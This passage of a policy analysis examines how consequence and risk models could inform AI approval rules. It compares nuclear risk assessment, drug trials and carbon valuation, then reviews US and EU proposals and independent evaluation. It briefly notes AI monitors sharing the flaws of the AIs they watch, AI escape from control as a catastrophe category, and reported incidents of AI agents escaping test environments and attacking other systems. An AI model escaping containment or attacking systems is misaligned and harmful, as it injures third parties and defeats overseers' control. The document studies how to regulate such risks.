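The NRC calls the calculated results "one input" and treats the boundaries in the table as approximate. It distinguishes uncertainty about a model's inputs and structure from uncertainty about what the model leaves out, which is difficult or impossible to measure. For instance, nobody can calculate how a plant's management affects its safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plant risk studies considered only damage to the core, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. The NRC suggests that operators can sometimes avoid the difficulty by designing a change so that it doesn't affect the parts missing from the model. Forbidding a grid AI to contact households is an example of the same approach.

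Regulators have come to rely more on these calculations. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published new rules for advanced reactors, as its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction* (2026) confirms. The law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes an expanded role for risk assessment under the new rules. Novel reactors have the shortest operating records, so their risk estimates will need more scrutiny than those for familiar designs.

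### What a reactor has that a general AI lacks

Reactor engineers take their failure rates from operating records and component tests, and use expert judgement to fill the gaps, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). They have these records because thousands of similar pumps and valves have run for decades. An AI system's behaviour can change with each new version or tool, so its past failures may be little help in estimating how often the next release will fail.

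A failed pump is also easier to recognise than a failed AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error in their output. It also argues that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended surroundings.

The safety layers in a nuclear plant are partly separated by physical means. An operator's mistake does not by itself disable the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. But an AI that monitors another AI may make the same mistake as the one it monitors if the developer trained both on similar data.

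For consequence modeling, the most useful feature of a reactor may be that it gives regulators a good place to stop the calculation before they reach harm to people. The NRC aims to keep the risk from a nuclear plant below 0.1% of the other risks people face. But when an operator wants to change a plant, the NRC normally uses core damage as a stand-in for the risk of cancer, and large early releases as a stand-in for the risk of quick death, instead of calculating cancers. This lets it base most decisions on how the plant behaves and skip Level 3 of the risk analysis, where the model has to predict where people are and what they do.

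Some AI risks have a similar stopping point. A regulator could build a fault tree for the theft of a model's weights, because theft requires a series of identifiable security failures. But there is no equivalent of core damage when millions of authorised users apply a system to their own purposes, because serious harm could follow even if every component works as its designers intended.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) aims to apply the nuclear industry's systematic method to AI without the failure data available for reactors. Assessors work through an AI's capabilities, knowledge, access to the world and areas of impact, trace paths from these to harm, and give each risk a band instead of an exact probability. This is a sensible way to find neglected dangers, which was also the Reactor Safety Study's main strength. It is less suited to checking numerical limits like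 those collected in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). British nuclear regulators, for instance, consider a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 unacceptable and one below one in a million broadly acceptable, and a wide band could easily contain both figures.

### Drug approval without a full model

Drug regulators rely far less on prediction when they decide whether to approve a drug. A company usually tests a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on a few hundred patients, then on several thousand. The regulator weighs the benefits and harms seen in those trials for a particular disease and dose. Nobody has to model the drug's effects on society. Trials randomly assign patients to the drug or to a control group, so the regulator can see how similar patients do without the drug instead of relying on a model to predict it.

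Drug trials can miss rare harms. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of affecting nobody in a trial of 3,000. If five million people later take the drug, about 500 will suffer it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and can restrict a drug or remove it from sale. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

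This works well partly because most drugs affect only the person who takes them. Antibiotics are an exception, because bacteria develop resistance as more people take them. A trial can show that an antibiotic cures patients, but not how soon it will stop working for everyone. General-purpose AI is more like antibiotics than most other drugs, because its effects depend on how many people use it and how others respond. It also has no equivalent of a stated disease and dose. Trials and later monitoring could still catch many faults in an AI service that the developer can switch off, but they offer much less protection once a developer has published the weights.

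### Britain replaces damage estimates with a target

British officials once valued emissions using damage estimates from the Stern Review, at £25.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2007. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) abandoned this approach for judging individual policies. Published estimates of the social cost of carbon ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon (about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide), and British law already required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. Officials would instead value a tonne at the cost of meeting that target.

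Suppose, for example, that a country can cut 40 million tonnes of emissions at £20 a tonne, another 40 million at £50 and another 40 million at £90. If its target is 100 million tonnes, it needs some of the £90 measures, so officials value every tonne at £90. They would approve a new scheme that cuts emissions for £70 a tonne and reject one that costs £110. If the target were 80 million tonnes, they would value every tonne at £50 and reject both schemes.

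A perfectly informed government would get the same number either way, because it would keep cutting emissions until preventing the next tonne cost as much as the damage that tonne would do. But the damage is so uncertain that officials could not find that point. The target came from advisers who wanted to keep the central estimate of warming in 2100 close to 2 °C and the chance of 4 °C below 1%. They limited the probability of 4 °C partly because they thought the damage at that level could be catastrophic and was very hard to value.

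Several reviewers advised the department. In *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation*, Watkiss (2009) called the change "reasonable and pragmatic" because the old values might have led the country to miss its targets or overshoot them. In *Peer Review Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, Helm (2009) warned that the costs of cutting emissions are very uncertain too, and criticised the department for not comparing past forecasts with what happened.

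Later events support that warning. The 2009 figures imply a value of £65 for a tonne emitted in 2025 outside the European carbon market, with an upper limit of about £98. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives the current value for 2025 as £273, with the same range of 50% either way. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference. Parliament also replaced the 80% target with net zero emissions in 2019, which requires more expensive measures. A target-based value can therefore change substantially when politics or technology changes.

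### The case for targets, and the trade-off inside them

Stern and Stiglitz (2021) make a broader case against relying on IAMs. They argue that the standard models overstate the cost of climate action and understate its benefits because they neglect extreme risks, unequal effects and failures in important markets. The Roosevelt Institute (2022) takes a middle position and wants the US government to calculate an SCC consistent with its climate targets, then use it to check the figures from IAMs.

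The main objection is that someone still has to choose the target. David Newbery, reviewing an earlier British proposal, noted that this choice depends on how much society values the result. In the invented example, moving from 80 to 100 million tonnes costs an extra £1.8 billion, so a government that chooses the stricter target judges that preventing those 20 million tonnes is worth at least that much. Hamilton (2009), in *Comments on Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, said that an appraisal without the SCC was not an economic analysis. He feared that if the damage exceeded the target-based value, Britain would knowingly approve harmful projects. Pindyck (2016), in *Taxes, Targets, and the SCC*, adds that there is no agreement on what the overall target should be.

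These objections are right, but the British approach is still defensible. A target lets a legislature settle a disputed judgement once and officials apply it consistently to hundreds of decisions. Helm thought governments needed both the cost of meeting the target, to choose policies, and the SCC, to check whether the target makes sense. The department also kept damage estimates as evidence for setting targets.

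A limit on AI risk likewise puts an implicit price on disaster. Suppose a regulator refuses a system worth $10 billion because it has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The refusal makes sense on average only if the disaster would cost at least $10 trillion. People may well think it would, but they should see that figure before they set the limit.

### Pindyck's three catastrophes

Pindyck's own proposal, to ask experts about catastrophic losses, keeps the damage estimate and drops almost everything else from the model. The experts would also estimate how far emissions would have to fall to prevent those losses. A rough SCC is then

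B / ΔE,

where B is the present value of avoiding the catastrophes and ΔE is the total number of tonnes cut.

In his example of three possible losses in fifty years' time, the expected loss is 7.5% of output. He describes the remaining steps only in general terms, so the figures that follow are illustrative. If world output is then $200 trillion a year, the expected loss is $15 trillion a year. If that loss continues forever, its value today is about $279 trillion at a 2% discount rate and $26 trillion at 5%. If preventing it requires cutting emissions by 30 billion tonnes a year for fifty years, ΔE is 1.5 trillion tonnes. The SCC is then about $186 a tonne at 2% and $17 at 5%.

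Anyone can follow this calculation and change it. An expert who thinks the chance of losing half of output is 10% instead of 5% can see at once that the SCC rises by a third. Pindyck also expects experts to agree more easily on a few catastrophes than on all the equations in an IAM.

The ratio is simple, but it gives the average value of all the cuts, and an official usually needs the value of the next one. If the first half of the cuts removed most of the danger, those tonnes would be worth far more than the rest. The method would also be harder to use for AI. Superforecasters and AI experts gave typical chances of extinction that differed by a factor of eight, so their values for the AI equivalent of the SCC would differ by the same factor, though it would be clear which disagreement caused the difference.

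### Searching for where a policy fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed another approach, called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed policy and run a model hundreds or thousands of times, under widely different assumptions, to find out when the policy fails. They then use a statistical search to look for the few conditions that the failures have in common, revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and repeat the test. Most analysts instead try to agree on the probabilities first and then look for the best policy. Water agencies have used robust decision making to plan for climate change.

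Suppose a regulator plans to let a developer release a cybersecurity AI to everyone, and counts the plan as a failure if yearly losses rise by more than $500 million. Out of 1,000 model runs, 120 fail. In nearly all of those, hospitals and small companies take more than 60 days to install security updates, and criminals adopt the AI within three months. The regulator now knows to investigate how quickly each of these would happen, and might have the AI released first to the organisations that repair software. The analysts chose the runs to cover many possibilities, not to match how likely each one is, so the 120 failures do not mean that the plan has a 12% chance of failing.

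This is a much better use of a doubtful model than taking a single estimate from it. It suits SaferAI's ransomware model, for example, whose loss estimates covered a 200-fold range. Like any simulation, though, it can't reveal failures the model can't represent.

### Choosing by smallest regret

Once analysts have found the important scenarios, they need a way to compare policies across them. One measure is regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario. A cautious decision-maker can choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This rule, called minimax regret, doesn't require probabilities for the scenarios.

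The next table applies it to an invented AI release. The first three columns of figures give the net benefit in billions of dollars. The expected value assumes scenario probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%.

| Option | Little misuse | Moderate misuse | Severe misuse | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 100 | 20 | −500 | 81.6 | 500 |
| Release in stages | 70 | 40 | −60 | 65.0 | 60 |
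| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Releasing to everyone has the highest expected value, because severe misuse is unlikely. But if severe misuse happens, the outcome will be $500 billion worse than if the regulator had refused. Releasing in stages is never more than $60 billion worse than the best choice, so it has the smallest maximum regret.

The regulator can also work out whether different probabilities would change the decision. If moderate misuse keeps its 8% chance, a staged release has the higher expected value once the chance of severe misuse passes 5.5%. Refusal becomes the best option only above 52%. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 40% would all recommend a staged release, so the regulator wouldn't need to settle their disagreement. If some of them said 2%, the disagreement could change the decision.

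Minimax regret depends heavily on which scenarios the analysts include, so anyone who controls the list can make any of the three options win. Without the severe scenario, a full release has the smallest maximum regret, at $20 billion. If someone adds a catastrophe in which a full release costs $5 trillion and a staged release costs $1 trillion, refusal wins, however unlikely the catastrophe is, because the rule ignores probability.

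Adding an option can also change which option the rule chooses, even if it doesn't choose the new one. Suppose that the regulator could release the AI only to organisations that defend computer systems. This would lose $20 billion if there is little misuse, gain $10 billion if misuse is moderate and gain $100 billion if it is severe. A staged release would now fall $160 billion short of the best choice in the severe scenario, while refusal would never fall more than $100 billion short. The new option's largest regret would be $120 billion, so the rule would switch from a staged release to refusal.

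A regulator that uses minimax regret should therefore publish the scenarios and options before anyone calculates a result, and let both the developer and its critics propose additions. It should also ask experts for a rough upper limit on the probability of the worst scenario. They may not be able to tell a 2% chance from a 6% one, but they can often rule out one in a billion or an even chance, which is knowledge that minimax regret doesn't use.

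## What would AI approval rules ask of such a model?

As of early December 2026, American federal law does not require a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover the most powerful ("frontier") models. The Institute for Law & AI describes both as transparency and incident-reporting laws. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but developers still decide what to release.

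Most company frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The developer tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if it can. The test doesn't estimate the harm that would follow, much as nuclear regulators stop their analysis at core damage. But someone has to decide which level of capability is too dangerous, and that decision depends on what they expect people to do with it. This judgement is usually unwritten, and a consequence model could replace it.

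Some of these thresholds already depend partly on forecasts. Anthropic's policy has one for AI that speeds up AI progress, which the company counts as reached if it either observes or expects the speed-up. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached this threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

European rules give consequence models a more explicit role. Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, agree to model how a severe risk could arise and to estimate its probability and severity. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable by criteria they choose. The risks they must consider include large-scale manipulation, which depends on how millions of people respond to what an AI tells them.

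The US government also reviews new models but has not published its criteria. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that President Trump had set up voluntary reviews by executive order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the testing framework in August without releasing it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the policy and received 132 pages of records, but these revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewers estimate consequences.

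### What the bills in Congress would change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards and relies on independent verifiers. In October, Politico published a fourth proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

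| Rule | Decision | Who decides | Standard of risk | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Release or internal use | Developer | Its own capability thresholds | Developer, to itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether to go ahead | Developer, under EU supervision | Its own criteria for acceptable risk | Developer |
| SB 53 and RAISE | What to publish and report | Developer | No limit on risk | Nobody, before release |
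| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Emergency suspension | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government |
| Anthropic's draft | Blocking a model | Federal court | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk | Government |
| MONITOR Act | Licence to release | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Danger, with independent verifiers to assess it | Developer |
| SAFE AI Act | Release, with testing before internal use too | Commerce Secretary | Federal safety standards | Developer has to meet them; government has to act to block |

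*Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (Nextgov, 2025) describes an earlier Senate bill that would have kept advanced AI off the market until it met safety criteria. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, says companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before a system is widely used.

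SAFE would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. To choose a limit, they would have to predict the harm from faster progress, which is at least as hard as predicting the harm from one release. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

### A benefit-risk test in the FRONTIER Act

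The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the clearest use for a consequence model. It would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions reduce catastrophic risk enough for an AI model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, given the probability and size of both. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this test the benchmark for the verifier's assessment.

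The comparison is similar to a benefit-cost calculation in DICE, except that the bill allows any benefit to count but restricts which harms do. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and only if it arises in certain ways, such as help with a weapon or an AI escaping control. In the ransomware model led by SaferAI, an AI that could do every benchmark task might cause $2.9 billion of losses in a bad year. Because those losses would be spread over many separate attacks, the verifier could leave them out while counting everything the same AI earned for honest users. Regulators could correct this by subtracting ordinary harm from the benefits before making the comparison.

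An AI model could also fail the test and still go on sale. The House text sets fines for developers who withhold information from the verifier or fail to respond to its report, but no penalty for failing the benefit-risk test, though later regulations could make some corrections mandatory. The verifier must refer a model to the Commerce Secretary only if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and must do so within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order must include an assessment that uses them, so a published consequence model could become part of the government's evidence.

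*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. Developers would have to report stolen model weights, loss of control and some kinds of deception even if nobody was harmed. These reports would start to give AI modellers the kind of failure records that nuclear engineers already have.

### One estimate, three verdicts

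Suppose that a consequence model estimates a 0.5% yearly chance that a release causes a catastrophe, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 2.5%, and that society will accept a chance of up to 1%. (These figures are invented. The House text gives a figure for the size of a catastrophe but not for its acceptable probability.) If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 24% chance that the true risk is above the limit.

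| Rule | What the rule requires | What the model gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer has to prove safety | 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% | 76% | No release |
| Government has to prove danger | More likely than not that the risk is above 1% | 24% | Release |
| Benefits have to outweigh risk | Expected yearly loss below $20 billion of yearly benefits | $8 billion if a catastrophe costs $1 trillion; $40 billion if it costs $5 trillion | Pass at the lower cost, fail at the higher |

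The expected loss uses an average risk of about 0.8%, because the high estimates pull the average above 0.5%.

With this much uncertainty, a developer could prove safety only if the central estimate were below 0.2%, and the government could prove danger only if it were above 1%. Between those figures, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Better evidence narrows the gap. If the estimate were uncertain by a factor of two in each direction instead of five, the developer could prove safety with a central estimate below 0.5%. With the 200-fold range of the ransomware model, the estimate would have to be below about 0.07%.

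Whoever bears the burden of proof therefore has the stronger reason to pay for evidence. Testing that narrows the range helps a developer that has to prove safety. If the government has to prove danger instead, the developer may benefit from less scrutiny, unless the law also requires it to test and share the results.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to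 consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. A judge who followed the draft literally would therefore leave out the benefits of blocking the model, which a benefit-cost analysis would include.

There are reasons to make the government prove its case. Officials can misuse the power to block a product, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". A company also can't prove it has thought of every danger, so a strict demand for proof of safety could stop almost any new system.

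The order of events matters as well as the burden. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, then defend the order at a hearing. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to win in court first. That delay might be tolerable for a service the developer can switch off, but if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, copies could spread before the court ruled.

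The word "imminent" creates another problem for forecasts. The House text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but a consequence model might show a serious chance of a catastrophe in two years and almost none this month. A court could decide that the risk is present as soon as the developer releases the AI model, in which case a consequence model would be useful. It could also wait for signs that the disaster itself is close, which would make a consequence model nearly irrelevant.

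### What outside reviewers need to see

In November 2026, METR, an independent AI evaluator, showed why a regulator shouldn't rely on a developer's own account. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used the company's internal data to estimate how fast its models were improving on well-specified tasks. The estimated rate was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

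An error in the estimated pace of AI progress affects many other parts of a consequence model. A risk report might assume that hospitals have a year to secure their computers before AI reaches some level of hacking skill. If AI improves twice as fast as expected, they have six months, and every estimate of attacks and losses that depends on that year will be wrong, even if the rest of the model is sound.

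Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason for secrecy, because publishing the evidence might increase the risk METR was trying to measure. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on the most important point. A regulator could see the evidence without making it public, and the House text takes this approach. Verifiers would see unredacted material and report any limits on their access, and officials could obtain the full report and challenge excessive redactions.

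Access doesn't make a reviewer independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still rely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they have picked. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, expects such auditors to compete to offer the "least bothersome audits".

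Letting a developer choose its reviewer can mislead a regulator even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose five reviewers estimate the same risk, with independent errors as large as the uncertainty in the earlier example. If the developer hires the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about a third of the true risk. This is the optimiser's curse again, except that the developer is selecting a model instead of a plan.

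Supporters of FRONTIER expect licences to keep verifiers from competing by lowering their standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that verifiers would compete on quality, speed and price, and would lose their licences for biased or shoddy work. The threat of losing a licence is useful, but a risk that a verifier missed might not cause a catastrophe for years, so officials would have few failures to judge the verifier by. A regulator could assign verifiers by lottery and pay them from a common fund, so that a developer couldn't reward a lenient one.

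### Delay, incumbents and false precision

One argument for requiring approval is that a developer profits from a release while strangers bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged the Senate in September to let the government set binding standards. They argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. Their argument was supported by incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law that binds all of those companies.

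Approval also delays benefits. If a system would bring $20 billion of benefits a year, a 90-day review costs about $4.9 billion. The review is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least half a percentage point. A regulator could use this calculation to set longer reviews for more dangerous systems, though the estimate of how much a review helps would be a guess until regulators had completed many reviews.

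The worry about incumbents is stronger, because a company with billions in revenue can more easily pay for evaluators, lawyers and a large consequence model than a new rival can. FRONTIER's July text partly addresses this by requiring an outside verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a company must meet both thresholds, so one that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would be exempt. Regulators could instead build a shared consequence model, much as American officials ran the same three climate models for every agency. Each developer would then supply only the facts about its own system.

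Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His November plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

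Anthropic would benefit from rules that its smaller competitors couldn't afford, so the charge of regulatory capture deserves attention. But a government that could block training could block Anthropic's too. The charge fits the company's October draft better, since the draft's self-certified evaluators and demanding court test would have suited a large developer. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws. Regulators can guard against capture by writing the methods themselves and giving critics the same access to them that developers have.

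False precision is the objection that applies most to a consequence model. If a law requires verifiers to weigh benefits against risks, they may produce a single number because the law seems to require one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Fathom praises FRONTIER for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing a single test method in law. Competition could reveal how much results differ between methods, but only if regulators see every verifier's result, not just the one the developer paid for.

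### What a regulator could ask to see

A regulator could start by asking the developer for a list of the model's assumptions. For each one, the developer would give the value, its source, whether anyone measured it, and how much the result changes if it is wrong. The list should also include what the model leaves out and how the developer uses AI in its own research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal for disclosing that use. Such a disclosure would have given readers of Anthropic's August report a way to question its account of the pace.

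The next document would be a rival model from a team independent of the developer. If the developer estimates a 0.5% risk and the rival team estimates 3%, the regulator should ask both teams to find the assumption that accounts for most of the gap, rather than average the estimates and hide the disagreement. One team may expect hospitals to repair their software in one month and the other in six, a difference that someone can investigate.

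Sensitivity tests would show how easily the verdict changes. Analysts would vary one assumption at a time, then several together. They would also remove each data source and each expert in turn, as critics did when they dropped Uzbekistan from the Kotz study, and report the point at which approval turns into refusal. In the earlier example, the benefits stop outweighing the risk once a catastrophe costs about $2.5 trillion. It is more useful to discuss whether a catastrophe might cost that much than whether the risk is exactly 0.8%.

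Developers should also provide a record of past predictions. Before each release, a developer could submit forecasts that can be checked within months, such as how quickly its models will improve, how many users will bypass the safeguards and how many serious incidents will occur. If the developer underestimated the pace of progress by half in each of its last three reports, the regulator should hesitate to accept the fourth. The record has to include every forecast, because a developer who chose which ones to submit could make a poor model look accurate. The record would be weak evidence about rare catastrophes, but the regulator would have no reason to trust a team's estimates of extreme outcomes if the team keeps misjudging ordinary ones.

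Finally, an approval should state the conditions that would end it. The House text requires a verifier to report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. An approval could go further and list the events that would end it, such as the model showing a capability that the assessment had ruled out, incidents exceeding a set number, or the retraction of a study that the model relied on. It should also name the person who has to act and the deadline, since central banks took at least ten months to replace the Kotz damage estimates. The regulator could require a developer who wants to publish a model's weights to run it as a hosted service first, because a hosted model can still be withdrawn.
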